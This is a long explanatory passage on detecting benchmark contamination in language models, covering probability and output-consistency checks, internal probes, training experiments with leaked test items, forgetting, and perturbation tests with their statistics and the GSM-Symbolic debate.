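Evaluators can also check the probability a model assigns to each test item. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so an unusually predictable item may have been in the training data, though some text is predictable anyway. In tests Braun cites on Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes up to 12 billion parameters, such checks did barely better than chance at telling training text from similar text that the developers had held out.

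Other researchers got better results by using newer text as the unseen examples, but those results may be misleading. Old and new texts differ in topic and style, and a classifier with no access to the model could also separate many of them.

If a service hides the probabilities, an evaluator can still check for memorisation by asking the same question many times. Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD) assumes that a memorised answer comes out almost the same every time. The evaluator generates one answer with no randomness and 50 with some, then counts how many of the 50 are within a few word-sized edits of the first. A high share suggests memorisation.

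*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) found that this often fails. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on items from GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a programming benchmark), repeating the leaked items up to ten times. Sela then tested whether CDD could distinguish leaked items from unseen ones, where chance is 50%.

Sela first fine-tuned the models by training a number of parameters equal to about 0.2% of each model's total. With ten copies of each item, CDD was right 50% to 51% of the time on the largest model, while a simple probability check was right 67% to 78% of the time. The models had learned something from the items, but CDD could not detect this because their answers still varied from one attempt to the next. When Sela fine-tuned every parameter, CDD reached 96% on GSM8K but stayed at 51% on MATH. With a single copy, CDD never exceeded 53%.

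CDD's developers reported good results on models with 7 billion parameters, so it may work better on larger models. The test was also easy for the probability checks, because Sela ran it right after training the models on the items. A leak in the middle of a long training run would probably be harder to detect.

A positive result from CDD doesn't prove that a model saw the item either, since a model may solve an easy problem in much the same way every time. In He, Zhao and colleagues' *LogitTrace* (2025), a check of this kind wrongly flagged 18% to 33% of clean items, depending on the model.

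### Probes of internal activity

He and colleagues developed a method that requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on models they can download. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the researchers converted the internal state into a provisional guess at the first digit of the answer. The guess tended to settle in earlier layers on items they labelled contaminated than on other items. They trained a small classifier to recognise this pattern.

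On Qwen2.5-7B, the detection method flagged 95.6% of contaminated items and 5.6% of clean ones. When the researchers reworded the items, it still flagged 63.1% of the contaminated ones, compared with 16.7% for a completion test. On French translations, it caught only 20%.

These figures depend on uncertain labels. Nobody outside Alibaba knew which items Qwen had trained on, so the problems labeled "contaminated" were older ones that the model could complete word for word. The clean problems came from other benchmarks, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart. One of the clean benchmarks, Minerva Math, dates from 2022, although He and colleagues say that all of them came out after the models.

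They also ran a better-controlled test, fine-tuning a model on chosen items while keeping the classifier fixed. The share of items the classifier flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, so training on an item does seem to change the signal. But by then the model could reproduce 78.5% of the items exactly, so the classifier missed many that the model had clearly memorised.

The classifier may also mistake easy questions for ones the model has seen, because early guesses would be expected to turn out right on easy questions too. It labelled 94.9% of MMLU's maths questions as seen, and the model was much more accurate on those than on the rest.

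Braun tried to build a stricter probe that corrects for differences in topic and style between the two sets of items. On real models, the uncertainty in the correction was larger than the signal. The one apparently significant result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for that uncertainty. Braun found nothing conclusive even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. For now, a positive result from an internal probe shows that a model processes two sets of items differently, and the evaluator still has to rule out every explanation other than contamination.

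### Why exposure doesn't settle inflation

If one of these checks comes back positive, the evaluator still doesn't know how many points to subtract. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete about 55% of MATH-500, so it had probably seen at least that share of the items. By the formula from the first section, perfect recall of those items would add about 33 points if the model's true ability were 40%, but only about 16 if it were 70%. If the model remembered the questions but not the answers, it might have gained nothing.

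Developers who have the training data can compare a model's scores on exposed and unexposed test items. OpenAI concluded from its own analysis that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results overall, while Meta estimated that it raised Llama 3's HellaSwag score by 14 points. But exposed and unexposed items may also differ in difficulty, so researchers have to add items to the training data themselves to isolate the effect of exposure.

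### Copies of a maths test in small models

Schaeffer and colleagues did this for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for which the model has to write out a solution. They trained models in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training text, with a separate model for each combination. The test set has 5,000 problems, or about 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words).

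Scores barely changed with up to ten copies of the test items in the training text, then jumped close to the maximum at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all its training text.

The gain vanished on the reworded and renumbered problems, where no reported result was above 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000. The uncontaminated models also scored practically zero.

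So the models had memorised solutions and learned no usable maths. However, models this small can't do competition maths anyway, so in the earlier formula their true ability was about zero and the whole score was inflation. The experiment can't show what happens when a capable model sees the same items, since such a model might solve the reworded versions without remembering anything.

Exposure left traces well before it raised the score. The researchers also measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the reference solutions (lower is better). They fitted a standard formula for how loss falls with *C*, the amount of computation used in training:

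**loss = *E* + *C*₀ × *C*^(−*α*)**

*C*₀ and *α* describe how quickly the loss falls, and *E* is the floor that no amount of training would get below. With no copies, *E* was 3.594, which corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of about 3% on average. With 316 copies, *E* was 0.0347, which corresponds to about 97%. Almost every model trained on one or more copies had a lower loss than the floor for clean data. That floor is extrapolated from five small models, but the comparison suggests that an evaluator could detect exposure in a model whose score had not risen.

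A model can answer a multiple-choice question from memory just by favouring the right option, but to recite a solution it has to get a long run of tokens right. Suppose it gives each correct token a probability of 99% and picks tokens at random according to its probabilities (a temperature of 1). It will recite a 50-token solution without error about 61% of the time, but a 500-token solution less than 1% of the time.

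A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score of models with 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, back to roughly the uncontaminated level. With ten copies or fewer, scores fell only by a factor of about two.

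Longer solutions were more fragile. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. The researchers explain this with a second formula, for the loss at the *t*-th token of a solution:

**loss at token *t* = *E* + *A* × *t*^(−*α*)**

The constants differ from those in the first formula. If *E* is above zero, every extra token adds a fixed risk of error, and the chance of finishing shrinks exponentially with length. If *E* is about zero and *α* is at most 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. If *α* is above 1, each token makes the next one so much easier that the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. Raising the temperature has roughly the same effect as lowering *α*.

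Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for contamination. It may work less well on a capable model. Randomness can also disrupt genuine reasoning, so a drop in score at high temperature wouldn't by itself show that the model had memorised the answers.

The researchers measured the effects of further training only as loss, so it's unclear how much it changed benchmark scores. Training on more fresh text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones, presumably because the new text diluted the copies of the test items.

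Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems also had opposite effects, improving test results for models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set and worsening them for models that had trained on more than ten. But on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were getting better at predicting solutions to new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. A model whose test score falls after fine-tuning may therefore have become better at maths.

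The team also found an error that lowered scores. The popular testing software they started with marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct, until they helped its developers fix the error in August 2025. A bug that large could hide a lot of score inflation.

### How models forget what they saw

The number of copies alone doesn't determine the effect, because models forget. Bordt and colleagues studied this forgetting with multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured training text in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues' main experiments used that amount, but many recent models are trained on far more.

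Among models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each test item in the training text raised accuracy by 5 points for a 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points when it was trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the optimal amount.

To study forgetting, the researchers put all the copies into an early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of this text, even items that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage. Forgetting stalled when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text. Models retained copies spread evenly through training better than copies bunched at the beginning or the end.

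The result was similar for a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model described earlier. After further training, the gain from four copies disappeared on two of the four benchmarks, and about 2 points of it remained on each of the other two.

Part of the explanation is a routine feature of training called weight decay. Each training step shrinks all of the model's parameters very slightly, which wears away what earlier steps contributed. After *n* steps, the remaining share of an earlier contribution is:

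**remaining share = (1 − learning rate × weight decay)^*n***

This version assumes a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, models forgot faster than this calculation predicts. The researchers used the calculation to make rough estimates that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. A leak in the other 90% of Llama's training data might still affect its scores.

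Bordt later repeated the contamination experiment with Pawelczyk, using a version of OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Including four copies of the test items raised the score by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The same numbers of copies had added about 16 and 43 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the first study, which trained on much less text and so had less opportunity to forget the items. Wei and colleagues, a separate group, also found that more clean text reduces the effect of contamination.

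In the repeat experiment, 144 copies still added 19 points, even though the effect of the same number had faded completely in the earlier forgetting test. This is probably because the copies appeared throughout training, as copies on the web might. Developers also often save their best maths and code data for the final stage of training, which leaves a model less time to forget any test items in it.

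All of these models differ greatly from current ones. Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model and 150 times as many as the largest that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained. Alibaba has trained Qwen models on up to 36 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many as the OLMo repeat used. None of these experiments included the reinforcement learning that now follows the first stage of training.

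Greater model size and extra training text have opposite effects, so it's hard to predict which is stronger in a full-size model. The balance may also differ between models in the same family. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount of text. It trained the 405B version on about as much text, but for a model that size this is only about twice the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues still saw large effects in their small models at twice the Chinchilla amount.

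Training on a great deal of text doesn't guarantee that a model will forget the test items it saw. Alibaba trained its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on trillions of tokens, many times the Chinchilla amount, and the maths version could still complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word.

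## Running a perturbation test and reading the result

Qwen's completions show that it had stored many of the MATH-500 questions, but not how many of its right answers came from memory. An evaluator can investigate this by changing the questions slightly, which researchers call a perturbation, and testing the model again. The score should stay about the same if the model worked out its original answers, but may drop if it recalled them. The perturbation gap is the score on the original questions minus the score on the changed ones.

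A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose a change.
2. Check that each changed item has a correct reference answer and is about as hard as before.
3. Run the model on both versions under the same settings.
4. Compare the results item by item.
5. Compare the gap with the gap of a model that never saw the originals.

Researchers usually skip the last step, which makes many published gaps hard to interpret.

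### Choosing the change

The table shows a problem from the MATH benchmark, slightly shortened, under four changes of increasing strength.

| Change | Item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ten people sit at a round table. Three of them, picked at random, give a talk. What is the probability that the three have consecutive seats? | 1/12 |
| Rewording | Ten chairs in a circle are all taken. Someone draws lots to choose three speakers. How likely is it that the speakers are side by side? | 1/12 |
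| Option shuffling | The original question as multiple choice, with 1/12 moved from option B to option D | 1/12 |
| New numbers | The original question with twelve people | 3/55 |
| New structure | The three speak in a set order. What is the probability that the second speaker sits next to both the first and the third? | 1/36 |

Rewording a question prevents a model from relying on a memory of the exact text. Shuffling the options prevents it from relying on a memorized answer letter, so this only works on multiple-choice items. Changing the numbers makes a memorized answer useless, but a model can still apply a memorized method, which here is to divide the number of runs of three neighbours (10) by the number of possible trios (120). That method gives the wrong result in the last version, where order matters and only 20 of the 720 ordered trios qualify.

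The last version is based on one by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*. They gave it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times, and the model got it right half the time. In about three of the ten wrong attempts, it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

Stronger changes detect more kinds of memorization, but they are more likely to make the item harder. The 1/36 problem is harder than the 1/12 problem even for someone who has seen neither.

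### Checking the changed items

If a changed problem has a wrong reference answer, every competent model loses a point on it. Huang and colleagues had 12 PhD students write the changes and a second person check each one. They then rechecked every problem where the model o1-mini disagreed with the reference answer. They also made sure every changed problem had a different answer from the original, so that a model couldn't score by repeating the old one.

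Templates can produce changed items in bulk. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Software checked that the original numbers still gave the original answer. The researchers read ten versions of each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right.

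Keeping the difficulty the same is trickier. In one GSM-Symbolic template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One longer version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the hour to $24. A second also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, scored 79.1% on the basic templates, 68.1% with one added clause and 41.8% with two.

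Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this steep decline as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but longer problems are harder for anybody, even with no memorisation involved. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 81% of four-step problems and 74% of six-step problems.

### Keeping the settings the same

Evaluators often show a model a few worked examples before each question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated those examples. Across the 30 characters they tried, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 to 29 percentage points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

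The questions were identical each time, so the models had the same chance to recognise them. An evaluator who accidentally changed the separator along with the wording could easily get a large gap in scores and attribute it to memorisation.

Average scores can also hide how much a model's results on individual items change with formatting. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on questions about tables, with each table presented in 35 layouts. No layout was consistently better or worse on average, but even for the most consistent model, the best and worst scores on the same item differed by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

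When the presentation changes, a model will normally get some items right that it had missed and miss others that it had got right. Using several changed versions of each item helps to average out these changes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that adding layouts made their rankings of models more reliable, and could help as much as adding test items.

### What the gap measures

The earlier formula for a contaminated score, *a* + *e*(1 − *a*)*x*, extends easily to changed items. Here *a* is true ability, *e* is exposure and *x* is recall. Let *b* be the share of recalled answers that the change defeats. On the changed items the model keeps only a fraction 1 − *b* of them. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

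**gap = *e*(1 − *a*)*xb***

In the 500-item example, recall added 30 right answers and raised the score from 60% to 66%.

- If the change defeats all recalled answers (*b* = 1), the model loses all 30. It scores 60% on the changed items and the gap is six points.
- If the change defeats half of them (*b* = 0.5), the model loses 15 and the gap is three points.
- If the change defeats none of them (*b* = 0), the model scores 66% on both versions and the gap is zero.

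The original score is six points too high in all three cases. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that the score wasn't inflated or that the change didn't stop the model from recalling memorized answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, *b* was close to 1 even for rewording. The next section explains why it can be close to 0 in other models.

The formula assumes that the changed items are exactly as hard as the originals. Suppose instead that the change doesn't stop the model from recalling any memorized answers, but makes 15 items it could previously solve too hard for it. The gap is still three points, as it was with *b* = 0.5, but none of it comes from recall.

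It also leaves out the possibility that remembering the original problem lowers a model's score on the altered version. Huang and colleagues gave models the original problem and its solution, then asked them to solve a version with a new structure. This corrected many wrong answers, but it also made many right answers wrong because the models followed the example too closely. A memorised original might mislead a model in the same way, which would make the gap between the two scores larger than the inflation in the original score.

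### Counting lost and gained answers

Because the model takes both versions of each item, the evaluator can compare them in pairs. Let *L* be the number of items the model gets right in the original version and wrong in the changed one (lost answers), and *G* the number where the reverse happens (gained answers). Items with the same result on both versions cancel out. With *n* items:

**gap = (*L* − *G*)/*n***

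**standard error = √(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*n*)/*n***

Suppose the model in the 500-item example loses 50 correct answers and gains 20. Its score falls by 30/500, or six points. The standard error is √(70 − 1.8)/500, or about 1.7 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2.8 to 9.2 points. If the change had no real effect, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

An evaluator who had only the two totals, 66% and 60%, would have to treat them as scores from separate tests. The standard error of the difference would then be about 3.0 points, and the interval would start at almost exactly zero. The paired comparison is much more precise because most of the luck in which questions were chosen affects both versions equally.

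With 100 items, of which 10 are lost and 4 gained, the gap is also six points. But the standard error is √(14 − 0.36)/100, or about 3.7 points, and the interval runs from −1.2 to 13.2. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The result is consistent with no drop or with a large one.

A gap clearly above zero doesn't show that memorisation caused it, so the evaluator also needs to test a model that never saw the originals, such as one whose developers finished collecting data before the benchmark came out. If the first model loses six points and this one loses four on the same 500 changes, memorisation can account for only two of the six. If both gaps have standard errors of 1.7, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4, so those two points could be due to chance.

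Good reference models are hard to find. Models old enough not to have been trained on the benchmark are usually weaker, and a weaker model may struggle more with awkward wording or larger numbers for reasons unrelated to exposure.

### New numbers and the argument over GSM-Symbolic

An early test with new numbers produced some of the largest gaps. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote problems from MATH so that software could generate new versions. Models that did well on the originals scored 58% to 80% lower, in relative terms, on the new versions, so a model that got 50% of the originals right would get between 10% and 21% of the new versions right. Srivastava and colleagues warned that more sophisticated prompting would probably make the gaps smaller.

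GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested 25 models on 100 original questions and new versions of them. 22 of the models scored lower on the new versions, though the drops varied a lot. Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4% and the chat version of Gemma 2 9B from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

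Mirzadeh and colleagues offered contamination as one explanation. They also concluded, much more broadly, that current language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

Desi Ivanova and two colleagues challenged this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). They tested each model's change in score separately and found that only four of the 25 changes were statistically significant. Of those four models, three did worse on the new versions and one did better. Looking at groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a general drop.

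Even four significant changes may be an overcount. For several models, the published table gives the base and chat versions exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score and standard deviation, which looks like a copying error. Two of the four changes, for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, depend on rows like this.

The critics also argued that the new questions were harder. In the GSM-Symbolic paper's example template, the number of toys a child has goes from 62 to between 100 and 500, and the number of bouncy balls goes from 14 to between 85 and 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models got additions of different sizes wrong. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the new ranges, compared with 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic.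 For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

This is one template out of 100, so it shows only that arithmetic errors could explain a drop like Phi-3.5-mini's. It's also debatable whether arithmetic errors count as failures of reasoning. The critics think they don't, since the model has already worked out which calculations to do.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they had widened the ranges only slightly, to get enough versions of each question, and that models handle numbers of this size well. They checked the calculations in the Gemma 2 9B chat model's answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If each problem took four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but the score fell by eight. So arithmetic seems to explain some of this model's drop but not most of it.

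They accepted that their results were not significant under the critics' statistical assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, a solver that really understands a grade-school problem should get it right every time, whatever names it uses. This is a fair standard for reasoning, but it doesn't help much in detecting contamination, because a model can be inconsistent on questions it has never seen.

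*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) settled part of the argument by rerunning 20 of the open models. Earlier critics had only totals, but this analysis used the result for every question and a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others. It found a significant change for eight of the 20 models.

They also confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers overall. After they corrected for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculations, which suggests that poor arithmetic had caused it. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

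The other 12 models may still have had smaller drops. The test used 5,000 changed questions but only 100 originals, and the worked example above shows how little 100 items can rule out. Even so, the evidence for memorisation is much weaker than the original paper suggested, though Długosz and colleagues tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

### Comparing practice problems with test problems

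The MATH benchmark has practice problems, which developers may use for training, and test problems, which they should not. Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from both sets and wrote two new versions of each. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one.

This comes close to the missing comparison with an unexposed model. If the simple versions were just a bit harder, scores should fall on both practice and test problems, but if models had memorised the practice problems, scores should fall mainly on those. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 18 models.

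| Model | Practice, original | Practice, simple change | Test, original | Test, simple change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

Across all 18 models, the average drop was 4.2 points on practice problems and 0.1 points on test problems. In the most extreme case, MetaMath solved about a third of the practice problems but only 7% once the details changed, about the same as its score on the test problems.

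I would expect exactly this pattern from memorisation, and it is hard to explain in other ways, though not impossible.

All the models answered the same problems, so if the changed practice problems were harder, every model would have lost points. With only 115 test problems, a single model's drop, such as Claude's seven points, could easily be noise.

The simple changes also lowered scores far less than the new numbers had in Srivastava and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues see this as progress in the models. That may be part of the reason, but differences in the problems and prompts probably matter too, since GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the best model in the earlier test, lost less than two points overall.

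Every model did worse on the hard versions. GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 39.4% and o1-mini from 94.3% to 78.5%. These problems are harder by design, so the drop in score can't show how much is due to memorisation and how much to difficulty. The researchers therefore read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looking for signs of the original problem. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation.

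In one case, the original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation, while the changed one asked for only the smallest. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave two integers, 10 and 13, instead of just 10. It may have remembered the original request or misread the new one. The percentages are based on eight errors for o1-mini and five for Claude, and on the researchers' judgement of what caused them.

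### Rewording

Rewording a question should be the mildest change, since the facts and the answer stay the same. Researchers often use a language model to do the rewording, so the results depend on how well that model rewords the questions.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on about 300 questions from each of ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions. Each model answered questions the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged. On the easy set, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral's from 84% to 74%. On the harder set, Qwen2.5's fell from 89% to 83% and Mistral's from 75% to 69%.

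Software checked that each rewording differed from the original and wasn't much shorter, but it couldn't check that the meaning was the same. Navarro Carranza read some of the rewordings and found that a few had added or dropped information, so some of the lost points may come from faulty questions. The test also had no unexposed model for comparison and no check for contamination, so it shows that these models are sensitive to wording but not why.

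Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave six larger models 100 MMLU questions in three forms: the original, a paraphrase, and an indirect version that describes the key people or things instead of naming them. The models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, a total drop of 7.0 points. In law and in ethics, the drop was 19.8 points.

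They take this as evidence that the models rely on familiar wording. There are several reasons to be cautious:

- Each subject had only about 17 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points means that a typical model lost three or four answers.
- An indirect question has an extra step, because the model first has to work out who or what the description refers to.
- DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the originals right, when guessing would give 25%. The scoring software may have failed to read its answers.
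- The average drop is 7.0 points in the table of models but 11.5 in the table of subjects, although both should summarise the same answers.

GPT-4o also wrote all the paraphrases, and its score rose by 8.9 points on them, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each dropped by more than 13 points. Questions may be easier for a model when they are in its own phrasing. Navarro Carranza avoided this problem by never testing a model on questions it had reworded.

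Reddy M and Karmakar also argue that law and ethics had the largest drops because those subjects had leaked the most. But the high exposure rates they cite are for accounting and philosophy, MMLU subjects they did not reword.

Some researchers treat even a rise in score as a sign of contamination. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had models relay 100 questions to copies of themselves, either as completely as possible or with parts deleted, reworded and mixed with irrelevant text. Several models did better with the damaged questions, and the researchers suggest that the scattered clues revived memorised answers. However, the test often combined several damaged versions of a question, which together may have kept details that the single complete version lost. Researchers should rule this out before treating a rise in score as proof of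 memorisation.

### Irrelevant details and newer models

The largest accuracy drops in the GSM-Symbolic paper came from adding irrelevant details to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With such details added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%.

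*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, suggests that many of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions may have been ambiguous. They hadn't released those questions, so the rerun used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added a supposedly irrelevant detail to each of 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 judged whether a sensible reader might take it into account. One rejected detail was that a later review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which plausibly does change the total. One accepted detail was that a worker had taken unpaid leave in an earlier month.

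On the full set, the drop was about as large as in the original paper. On the 117 questions that passed the check, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original test, so better models can't fully explain the smaller drops.

The check may have been too strict, keeping only details that are very easy to ignore. A second model accepted 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the two models often disagreed about borderline cases. But the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the questions the second model accepted.

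Gaps seem to have shrunk since early 2024, from more than half of the score in Srivastava and colleagues' test to a few points in most later ones. It's hard to say how much of this is due to better models, because the tests also improved. Perturbation tests of the leading models of late 2026 seem to be rare. Długosz and colleagues' 2026 paper covers only older models, and none of the six models in Reddy M and Karmakar's study is from 2026.

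The formula also predicts small gaps for strong models, whether or not they have memorised anything. If a model has a true ability of 95% and the same exposure and recall as before, even a change that made every recalled answer useless would reduce its score by only about four answers out of 500, far too few to distinguish from the answers it would gain and lose anyway.

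## When memorised answers survive a changed question

In the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, memorisation stopped helping once an item changed. Other models still produce the right answer from memory after the change, so their scores can be badly inflated without any perturbation gap.

Whether a model can still recall a memorised answer depends on how the question changes. It may recall the answer when the question is reworded but lose it when the numbers change. Which changes a memorised answer survives seems to depend on how many versions of the question appeared in the training data, how late in training they appeared, how well the model understands the questions, and whether the change alters the answer.

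### Training on reworded test items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, gave the first clear demonstration that memorised answers can survive a changed question. They had GPT-4 reword the items in a benchmark. A program compared each new version with the original, and if the two overlapped too much, GPT-4 tried again. A string search would therefore not flag the reworded copy as contamination. They fine-tuned models on this copy and then tested them on the original benchmark.

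In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. In the reworded version the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them, but her name, the numbers and the order of events stay the same.

The table gives the percentage of original items that the larger models got right. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 for programming.

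| Benchmark and model | Before | After training on the original items | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 100 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 100 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 100 | 81.1 |

The HumanEval score was well above GPT-4's 67.0%. For MMLU, training went through the reworded items 16 times. The before and after scores on MMLU and GSM8K aren't perfectly comparable, because the untrained model had five worked examples in its prompt and the trained model had none. But that difference can't account for gains of 31 and 67 points.

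The middle column gives a rough estimate of how much rewording reduced the gain from training. Training on the original GSM8K items added 71.3 points and training on the reworded ones added 66.6, so rewording reduced the gain by only about 7%. On MMLU it reduced the gain by about 31%, in a run where GPT-4 reworded the answer options as well as the questions. When GPT-4 reworded only the questions, the trained model scored 89.9%.

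Reworded test items can get into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues also searched public training data for them, using an embedding search to find the closest passages and GPT-4 to judge whether they posed the same problem. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval. In samples from two large pretraining collections, the overlap was between 8% and 18%.

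### A few passes late in training

A perturbation test works the other way round. The model has usually seen the original item, and the evaluator tests it on the reworded one. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tested models in this direction in *When Benchmarks Leak*, while looking for ways to correct contaminated scores.

They fine-tuned three open models on a mix of general instructions and leaked test items, with each leaked item appearing three times. They also fine-tuned a clean version of each model on the general instructions alone. Then they tested both versions on leaked items and on paraphrases of them. These are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU.

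| Model | Clean, original items | Clean, paraphrases | Contaminated, original items | Contaminated, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1 | 43.4 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6 | 56.5 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

The contaminated Mistral and the clean one both lost 1.7 points on the paraphrases. An evaluator who ran a careful perturbation test, including the comparison with an unexposed model, would have found no sign of memorisation, even though the contaminated model's score was 44 points too high.

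With a clean version of the same model to compare, it is easy to work out *b*, the share of recalled answers that the change defeats. Take the inflation on the paraphrases, divide it by the inflation on the originals, and subtract the result from 1:

**_b_ = 1 − (inflation on changed items)/(inflation on original items)**

For Qwen2.5 this gives 1 − 20.1/23.5, or about 0.14. It is 0.03 for Llama 3 and zero for Mistral. Most of the inflation was recall of particular items, but not all of it, because the models also improved somewhat on MMLU questions they had never seen.

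Results were similar on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Across both benchmarks, paraphrasing cost the contaminated models between 0.5 and 3.3 points.

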